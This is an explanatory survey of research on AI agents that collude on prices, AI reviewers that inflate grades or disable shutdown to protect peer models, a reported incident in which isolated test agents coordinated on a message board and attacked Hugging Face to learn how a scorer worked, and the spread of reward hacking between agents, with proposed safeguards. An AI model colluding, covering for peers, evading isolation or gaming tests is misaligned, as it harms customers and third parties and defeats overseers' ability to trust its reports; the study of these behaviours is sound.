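Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets its price every morning. At the competitive price, neither station could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both stations would charge. If its rival charges the monopoly price, a station has to weigh what it would gain today by undercutting that rival against what the rival would do tomorrow, as with Drexler's repeated decisions.

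Say each station earns 10 a day while both charge the high price. A station that undercuts earns 18 that day, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 6 a day from then on. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. A station does at least as well by keeping its price high if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) = 2/3.

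| Discount factor | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 |

A business that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, so most real sellers are patient enough. The stations don't need to communicate, since each can see the other's posted prices.

The condition shows only that a high price can last once both stations charge it, not how they would get there or which of many possible high prices they would choose. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the theory of repeated games in general, which describes the outcomes firms can sustain without predicting which one they will reach. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

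### From trial and error to written instructions

Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and to punish a rival that cut its price. But Q-learning needs long training, so it was doubtful that a real shop would use it.

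A language model can start work at once from a written instruction. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's group had designed. Each firm's share of customers is

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − p_j)/0.25)),

where p_i is the firm's own price, the sum runs over all the firms, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make. With two firms, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Several later experiments use the same formula, which makes their prices easy to compare.

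Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round the agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, together with their own sales, profits and notes, and then each set a price. They did not know the formula and could not send messages. The researchers told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but tried two endings for the instructions. In the first, they told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged agents to experiment and reminded them that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

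Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. The agents given the first version already knew that lower prices sell more, so the reminder did not work by giving them new information.

Fish and colleagues then looked for fear of retaliation in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

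Actual retaliation was much milder than the permanent punishment in the petrol station example. Under the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one firm was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. The response was even smaller under the second version. Agents may keep prices high because they expect rivals to respond to a cut with a price war, even if the rivals would not do so.

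The wording effect also appeared in a newer model, though prices were lower. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second version, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level.

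A merchant could cause collusion without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

### When the agents differ

In the main experiments of both studies, every firm used the same model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when the agents differ. Most of their agents ran on the open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped early if the firms' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row. They made agents patient or short-sighted by including a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in their instructions.

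Prices are reported as percentages above $1.47, the competitive price for two firms. But the competitive price falls as firms join the market, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The last column below therefore places each price on a scale from the competitive price (0) to the monopoly price (1) for that number of firms.

| Agents | Average price | Above $1.47 | Position from competitive (0) to monopoly (1) |
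|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program no longer learning | $1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| One large model, one small | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
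| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

Prices fell sharply when the two agents had different time horizons or information, or when one was a different kind of program. They hardly fell when the models differed only in size. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although this pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models.

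Three firms charged exactly what a monopolist would. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails to emerge with five firms, whose prices never settled. But the lowest price in each market's final round still averaged $1.51, which is 15% above the competitive price for five firms, and the other firms charged at least as much.

A repeat of the main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per test. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31. The average fell to $2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to $2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. These differences between the agents weakened collusion, as measured by price, but customers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

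### Four vendors in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied the vendor instead. Each of four firms used the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. All the agents had the same instructions and saw the same 20 rounds of history. Lee tested every combination of one, two or four vendors, with the firms divided equally among them. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and Lee measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

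Collusion should be harder for four firms than for two. By the reasoning in the petrol station example, a firm in this market needs a discount factor of about 0.39 to resist undercutting one rival at the monopoly price, but 0.56 to resist undercutting three. With four firms, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The profit index in the next table is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

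| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
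| GPT and DeepSeek | $1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The profit index depended much more on which models were present than on how many there were.

Gemini agents pushed prices up. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly settled at whatever level they had reached, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals', and the rivals responded each time, so only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Prices could still be high in markets that didn't settle. In the market with only GPT agents, customers paid more than a cartel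 would have charged, and the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the agent that raised the price profited less than the other. The Gemini firms charged an average of $1.85 and the DeepSeek firms $1.79, and that six-cent difference moved about a quarter of the possible collusive gain from the Gemini firms to the DeepSeek firms. Lee points out that a regulator who looks for the firm that led prices up will find one that gained relatively little, while a regulator who looks for the firm that gained most may find one that never raised its price.

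Retaliation doesn't explain these markets well. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. In four runs, all the Gemini agents stayed at $3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. "Collusion" is a poor term for this arrangement because it hurt every agent involved. Economists have had a similar dispute about Q-learning, where some prices that look collusive may arise only because the programs stopped exploring too soon. Customers pay the high price in either case, but the remedy may depend on whether a threat of punishment or a failure to experiment keeps it high.

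Lee's evidence on particular mixtures is weaker than it looks in the table. In the main test, none of the differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts remained significant after Lee corrected for making seven comparisons. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed direction between the first ten runs and the second ten. The fall in the market with all four vendors was more consistent, but that is only one combination, and it includes the GPT agents that unsettled every other market they joined.

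### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly varied different things.

| | Keppo and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Mostly two | Four |
| What differed between firms | Patience, information, kind of program or model size | Vendor |
| What stayed the same | Usually the model | Instructions and information |
| Reasoning | Yes | Off or minimal |
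| Past rounds shown | 100 | 20 |
| Longest run | 1,000 rounds | 200 rounds |

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell most when agents differed in their goals, in what they could see, or in whether they were language models. A short-sighted agent is not deterred by the threat of a future price war. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices has trouble noticing a cut or following a rise. A Q-learning program chooses prices using a table of learned values, and the language model's steady prices did not lead it to hold its own price steady.

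The models in Lee's markets came from different vendors, but all four were language models with the same goal and the same view of the market. Drexler's diversity condition requires different histories and opposed goals, and these agents had at most different histories. The earlier study came closest to changing the vendor when it paired a large model with a small one, which also hardly affected the price.

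Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of firms that chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This result from another kind of market supports the view that using different vendors does little to prevent collusion, though the study covered only two firms at a time.

The starting price also matters. Two patient agents in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments already charged well above the competitive price, which left plenty of room for a difference between the agents to lower prices. Four DeepSeek agents in Lee's study charged only $1.51, and adding Gemini could easily raise that. The number of firms probably explains less, since four Claude agents settled on a high price within 15 rounds, while four DeepSeek-R1 agents took an average of 542 rounds to settle on a lower one.

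A direct test would give models from several vendors different goals and information in the same market. Bichler and colleagues tested part of this by changing what identical agents could see in a market like Calvano's. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the detailed history with a summary roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price. Doing both narrowed the gap further. Asking agents for a range of prices with probabilities, instead of one price, made little difference by itself.

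Information had a less reliable effect when the agents differed. In a market for identical products, an agent with the full history competed against one with only a summary. When both could see prices, they ended near the maximum of 0.36. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, the average fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. That agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to them. Each result comes from a single run, so it shows that hiding prices can fail, but not how often.

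For the dam, this suggests that buying firm C's model from another vendor would do little to stop the gates from opening late, because the new model would operate under the same contract, with the same penalty for false alarms and the same view of B's forecasts.

### One supplier for competing landlords

In all these experiments, the firms could learn about one another only through the market. Real competitors may also buy pricing software from the same company. Fisher (2025) points out that "algorithmic collusion" covers several ways pricing software may let competitors undermine competition, and that software that learns to do so without instructions is only one of them.

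RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, and that its software used the combined data to recommend what each should charge. On this account, separately owned landlords lost their informational independence by sharing a supplier, even though they did not need to talk to one another or see one another's figures.

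Such a supplier could raise rents in two ways. It could make price cuts easier to detect, since a landlord who offers a tenant a free month may not advertise it. Keppo and colleagues extend the usual condition for collusion to cover this. If a rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the petrol station condition becomes

δ ≥ 8/(8 + 4ρ).

If the rival notices every rent cut, δ must be at least 2/3, as before. The minimum rises to 0.8 if the rival notices half the cuts, and to 0.95 if it notices one in ten. Shared data raises ρ, the chance that a cut is noticed, so less patient landlords can sustain high rents.

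The supplier could also coordinate rents directly. Suppose two landlords would each lose tenants by raising the rent alone, but both would gain if they raised it together. Software that advises both can recommend the increase to them on the same day, so neither has to fear retaliation or guess what the other will do. This only works if enough landlords follow the advice.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on hidden prices as experimental support for the government's case. It supports the first mechanism better than the second. Their agents could no longer see a competitor's prices, but no supplier pooled private data or advised both sides.

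The case against RealPage itself led to a settlement. In 2026, the Justice Department published a proposed final judgment in the Federal Register, aimed at the use of competitors' private information in pricing software. Such a judgment needs a judge's approval after a public comment period, and a settlement leaves the allegations untested at trial. Regulators also still face a practical problem, because rent records reveal both what competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay. Keppo and colleagues note that limiting information about customers' willingness to pay can hurt customers.

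Lee recounts a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the stations sharing a software supplier, but also with separate programs learning to avoid price wars.

Coordination can also develop between companies at different steps of a sale. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so customers lost out even though the companies had no agreement. This is closer to the dam case, where A, B and C do different jobs and are not competitors.

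### Remedies that researchers have tested

Garra compared three remedies in two-firm markets, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and both versions of the instructions from the GPT-4 experiment. The index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | What it changes | Index, first version | Index, second version | Runs above the competitive price, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
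| None | Nothing | 0.57 | −0.17 | 100% |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | The agents' instructions | 0.24 | −0.04 | 86% |
| A penalty that grows with overcharging | The agents' profits | 0.08 | −0.09 | 43% |
| A third seller with random prices | The market | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0% |

Each figure comes from seven runs of one model, so the order of the remedies is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

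Instructing agents not to collude is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect is the least predictable. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and two patient agents cut their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The studies used different models, markets and wording, any of which could explain the different results. A firm also has little reason to add an instruction that nearly eliminates its profit, and a regulator would have trouble checking whether it had.

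A penalty gives the agents a reason to change that doesn't depend on how they interpret an instruction. In the petrol station example, if each station expects to pay a fine of f for every day that both keep the high price, collusion earns 10 − f a day and can last only if δ is at least (8 + f)/12. A fine of 2 raises this threshold from 0.67 to 0.83. With a fine of 4, collusion earns no more than competition, so it isn't worthwhile however patient the stations are. Garra's agents did not know the formula for the penalty and saw only that their profits were lower. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly when setting the penalty, but a real regulator would need a good estimate of it.

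Adding the third seller had the strongest effect, partly through ordinary competition. Its prices were random and centred on the old competitive price, so the other two could not draw it into a high-price pattern. An extra seller that watches its rivals may help much less. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, four identical agents reached the maximum price in round 74 and stayed there.

Price information is harder to control in a shop, where customers have to see the prices and rivals can look too. It is easier to control where prices are private, as many rents are. The RealPage judgment does this by restricting what the vendor may do with its clients' data.

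Requiring competitors to use different vendors would be the most literal form of separation, but in these experiments it could have raised prices. If a regulator had made two of the four firms in Lee's DeepSeek market switch to Gemini, the average price would have risen from $1.51 to $1.82.

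## AI reviewers asked to judge other AI systems

Unlike competing sellers, who benefit when their rivals' prices are high, a model that reviews another system's work usually gains nothing by passing bad work. This is partly why split designs rely on such reviewers. The dam's operator, for instance, might have a model grade firm B's forecasts, and stop using B's system if the grade is too low. But the reviewer may soften its grade if it has information that a low one would end the use of B's system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested models in tasks where an honest assessment would lead to another model's shutdown.

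### A failing grade that means shutdown

Potter and colleagues used eight models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Each worked as an agent for a fictional company called OpenBrain, with no instruction to protect other models.

The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same group, describes the six scenarios in detail. Two of them tested for inflated assessments. In one, the model read a year of revenue and cost figures for another AI agent and graded its finances from A to C. The agent had lost money and deserved a C, which would trigger its shutdown. In the other, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below 80% (90%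 in some versions). The agent's true score was always too low, but slightly lenient marking could raise it enough to prevent the shutdown. For example, an agent with 14 correct answers would reach 80% if the model accepted two wrong ones.

In the other four scenarios, the model could go further by interfering with the shutdown process, saving the other agent's files against instructions, or behaving differently when it believed nobody was watching.

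While working, the model came across a record of its past dealings with the other agent. The record described 47 rounds of games in which players do well by trusting each other. The researchers wrote three versions of this record.

| History | Trust score out of 10 | Rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which both cooperated, of 15 | Share of its money the agent gave to a common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
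| Cooperative | 9.5 | 14 | 90–100% |
| Neutral | 5.2 | 7 | 40–60% |
| Uncooperative | 2.1 | 2 | 0–10% |

They chose games because games had nothing to do with the task, so the model would have less reason to think it needed the other agent's help with its work.

A reviewer can also give a high mark by mistake. The researchers therefore ran a baseline in which no policy mentioned shutdown, and measured

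inflation = share of inflated grades with the shutdown policy − share of inflated grades without it.

If a reviewer passes the failing agent in 30 of 50 trials with the policy and in 10 of 50 without it, the inflation is 40 percentage points. Subtracting the pass rate without the policy removes ordinary marking errors and any generosity that doesn't depend on the threat of shutdown.

### What the reviewers did

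All eight models protected the other agent in at least some scenarios. They protected cooperative agents more, but also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. The highest rate Potter and colleagues report, 99%, covers every kind of misconduct, so it is a poor guide to how often reviewers inflated grades. That figure probably comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which disabled a cooperative agent's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

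*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) summarises what an earlier version of the study found about inflated grades, but gives no percentages. Gemini 3 Pro inflated grades most often, and GPT 5.2 did so at a moderate rate regardless of the history. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. After a refusal, the operator has no grade but knows that someone else needs to do the review, whereas an inflated grade looks like any other pass.

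Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. They may have been playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. The prompts may also have contributed. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models seldom schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Song said her prompts contained no such language. But they ended with a general instruction to keep working until nothing was left to do, and told the model it did not need permission to finish the task. The follow-up includes a test without that instruction.

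### The reviewer and its peer had the same name

By default, the reviewer and the agent it judged had the same model identity. For example, a Gemini model was called "Gemini Agent 1" and reviewed "Gemini Agent 2". The main experiment therefore provides little evidence about a split between vendors, where a Gemini model might review a Claude model.

To fill this gap, the follow-up paired each of three reviewers (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) with four agents: one from its own family, one from a competing closed model, one called Llama after Meta's open models, and one with the invented name Alpha. The supplement describes this design but reports no results, so it is unclear from the available evidence whether reviewers protect other families as much as their own. Dietrich writes that the behaviour is substantially stronger when models share an identity, but gives no figures.

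The closest evidence comes from a study of a different behaviour. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured whether five newer models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. They might also be more lenient when grading those models, but a model can comfort another agent and still grade its work honestly.

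Even a clear result from the follow-up would have limited relevance to the dam. Changing "Gemini Agent 2" to "Llama Agent 1" usefully isolates the effect of a name, but no Llama model takes part. The reviewer sees only a label, a written history and a file of prepared work. Two real systems could recognise each other's style, react to each other's decisions and build up a history of their own, so a test of B's and C's models would have to run both.

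### An independent replication

In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, researchers from the Second Look Fellowship repeated the tests on five of the eight models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.7. They ran only the tests that had given statistically significant results the first time. In most scenarios, models again protected cooperative agents more than uncooperative ones.

The size of the effect was less consistent between the studies. Rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication's text gives 50 trials per combination of model, scenario and history, but its settings table lists 50 for the original study and 100 for the replication. If both studies ran 50 trials and the true rate was 50%, their measured rates would differ by no more than about 20 points 95% of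 the time, so chance could explain gaps of 10.

It probably doesn't explain all of the difference for Gemini 3 Flash, because the original researchers also got different results from their published ones when they reran the model in their own unchanged setup. Google may have changed the model without renaming it, though outsiders can't tell.

The replication also included a new test that kept the history the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee, whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AI agents. The models had not overlooked the change, since a separate model that read only their reports correctly identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of cases.

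### Leniency or loyalty

The reviewers protected AI agents and people about equally, which suggests a general reluctance to give an assessment that will hurt someone rather than loyalty to AIs as a group. The extra help they gave cooperative agents does look like loyalty to a trusted colleague, whether AI or human. However, the test covered only one way of telling the model about its history, and the samples were so small that it could have missed a moderate preference for AIs.

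Judges can also become more lenient even when they have no history with the system they are judging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models label 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer four times, once with neutral instructions and three times with a short statement about the scores' consequences, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the share of answers labelled unsafe on two sets of safety questions.

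| What the judge learned | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to permanent shutdown | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| High scores lead to use by millions of people | −2.8 | +0.4 |

These averages, calculated from the paper's detailed results, are mostly smaller than the roughly 3 points in its summary. The largest drop on either set was for borderline answers on HarmBench, where one judge's rate of unsafe labels fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. This drop occurred when high scores would lead to wider use, not when low scores would lead to shutdown.

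The results fit a general shift toward leniency better than solidarity among AIs. If the judges were trying to protect other models, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but on HarmBench it had the smallest. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because judges also raised fewer false alarms about harmless answers. However, the differences are small, and the judge models are fairly old.

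If reviewers favored their own model family, the operator could buy a reviewer from another vendor. Changing vendors does much less about a reluctance that most models share. Changing who pays the reviewers, as Gujarat's reformers did, would not fix it, because these reviewers had no fee to lose.

Leniency weakens a check even when nobody has colluded. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of the serious faults in B's forecasts but stays silent about a third of those when a report would end B's contract. It then reports only 60% of serious faults. If a second reviewer behaves the same way but independently, 84% of serious faults will be reported by at least one of them. If both reviewers stay silent in the same cases, that figure is only 66%.

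Leniency is also most harmful when the operator most needs an accurate review, because a lenient reviewer inflates grades more when a bad grade would have serious consequences. These errors all run in the same direction, so they don't average out over many forecasts as random errors may. A deceptive system that could predict this leniency would be less deterred by the review, even if it had not coordinated with the reviewer.

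### Hiding the author and the consequences

TRUST, a system under development, scores the quality of political statements. Three models assess each statement from different viewpoints, and a supervising model combines their assessments. The supervisor can currently see which model wrote each assessment. Dietrich proposes removing the model names from everything the supervisor reads, much as human examiners often mark papers without knowing who wrote them. A separate log would keep the names so that people could still trace each assessment to the model that wrote it.

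Dietrich has not tested this in TRUST. A reviewer might still recognise a model by its writing, though Dietrich considers this unlikely in short texts that follow a set role. He suggests a simple check: show the texts to a language model and ask which model wrote them. If it guesses correctly more often than chance, removing the names isn't enough. Removing them also wouldn't stop judges from favouring answers that resemble their own, since the resemblance is in the answers.

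If the main problem is that the reviewer is lenient with everyone, hiding the author's name may achieve little. There is better evidence for hiding the history between the two systems, since both the original study and the replication found that this history affects the reviewer. The operator could use a reviewer that keeps no memory between reviews, as Drexler recommends for other reasons.

The operator can also hide the consequences of the report from the reviewer. None of these studies tried this as a safeguard in a working system, and Gupta and colleagues leave blind review to future work. But Gupta and colleagues, with their neutral instructions, and Potter and colleagues, with their baseline, partly tested it by comparing a reviewer that knew the consequences with one that did not. Any inflation that Potter and colleagues measured disappeared when the policy did not mention shutdown.

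At the dam, the reviewer could report the error in each forecast without knowing the pass mark or what happens to a supplier that fails. A simple program could then calculate the grade, and a person could decide whether to keep B. This applies separation of duties to the review itself, but a reviewer that doesn't know what the forecasts are for may treat an error of 20 centimetres as trivial when it is enough to flood a farm. The operator can reduce this problem by telling the reviewer which errors are dangerous without saying what they would mean for B, although a capable model may guess.

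Reading the reviewer's reasoning is a less dependable safeguard. In the replication, when Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions to protect another agent, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and gave a justification. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 pieces of reasoning by one of their judges for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. This is a little surprising, since the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and the search may have missed something. But an operator who relied on such a search would have had no warning that the verdicts had shifted.

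A more direct approach is to plant known faults. The operator could give the reviewer 200 faulty forecasts and mention in half of them that B will lose its contract if it fails. If the reviewer reports 90 of the 100 faults without the warning and 75 of the 100 with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator should repeat the test whenever the reviewer's version or settings change, because these can affect the result. In the replication, letting models reason for longer made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to save another agent's files against instructions, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to do so.

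## AI agents working in groups

A reviewer that works alone can be lenient, but it cannot plan anything with the system it reviews. Agents that work at the same time may find ways to communicate, even when their operator has tried to keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the others. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

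Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but gained nothing from the attack because the scorer did not check methods.

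Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR found that they joined because they expected it to help the group's work on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Some agents refused, and a few called the attack unethical. Their refusals could not stop it because the others did not need their approval, which in Drexler's terms means the scheme was not sensitive to defectors.

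In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible, as Willison recounts. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. The company realised its test was connected to the breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

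### What separate organizations would have changed

About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows that isolation can fail, but not that agents from different developers would have cooperated. OpenAI believes the agents sought one another out because of training in which it had wanted them to collaborate. A model with different training might have ignored the message board. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but mentions no case in which agents from two companies shared one.

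Splitting the agents across separate organizations would probably have made this board harder to set up, because it depended on a service that OpenAI ran for all of them. Groups of agents running on different companies' systems would not have shared that service. They might still have found each other elsewhere, as some of OpenAI's agents also exchanged files through outside services.

Organizational independence helped with detection because Hugging Face had its own servers and logs and a strong incentive to look for intruders. But as the victim, it could only discover an attack that had already reached it. An outside monitor with access to the agents' activity could have warned of the attack earlier.

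METR's investigation was not fully independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a model from another developer would have removed this dependency, although that model might have been lenient for other reasons.

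### Copying a teammate's cheat

The message board spread practical information as well as a willingness to cheat, so the incident cannot show how much each contributed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a simpler form of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

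Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Once the record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated without any help from the experimenter. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

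In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. If the reviewer judged the new cheats equally well, it would probably accept none of them, so the finished product would be safe even though the team's behaviour had got worse. Deleting rejected work from the record might prevent the copying, but Vaid has not tested this.

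Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked any work as accepted. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they warned the others about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

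Warnings worked best before the system had approved a cheat. In small teams, 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat they had seen was unlabeled, compared with 82% if it was marked "accepted".

### Whether cheating crosses model families

In one experiment, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to several other models. Seeing it raised cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, so its true cheating rate is probably below about 4%. No team contained live agents from different model families.

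Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models until the models cheated on programming tasks, then gave the models' work to other models as examples. The table shows how often these other models cheated after seeing ten examples.

| Model that saw the examples | Examples from a Qwen-based agent | Examples from a Gemma-based agent |
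|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
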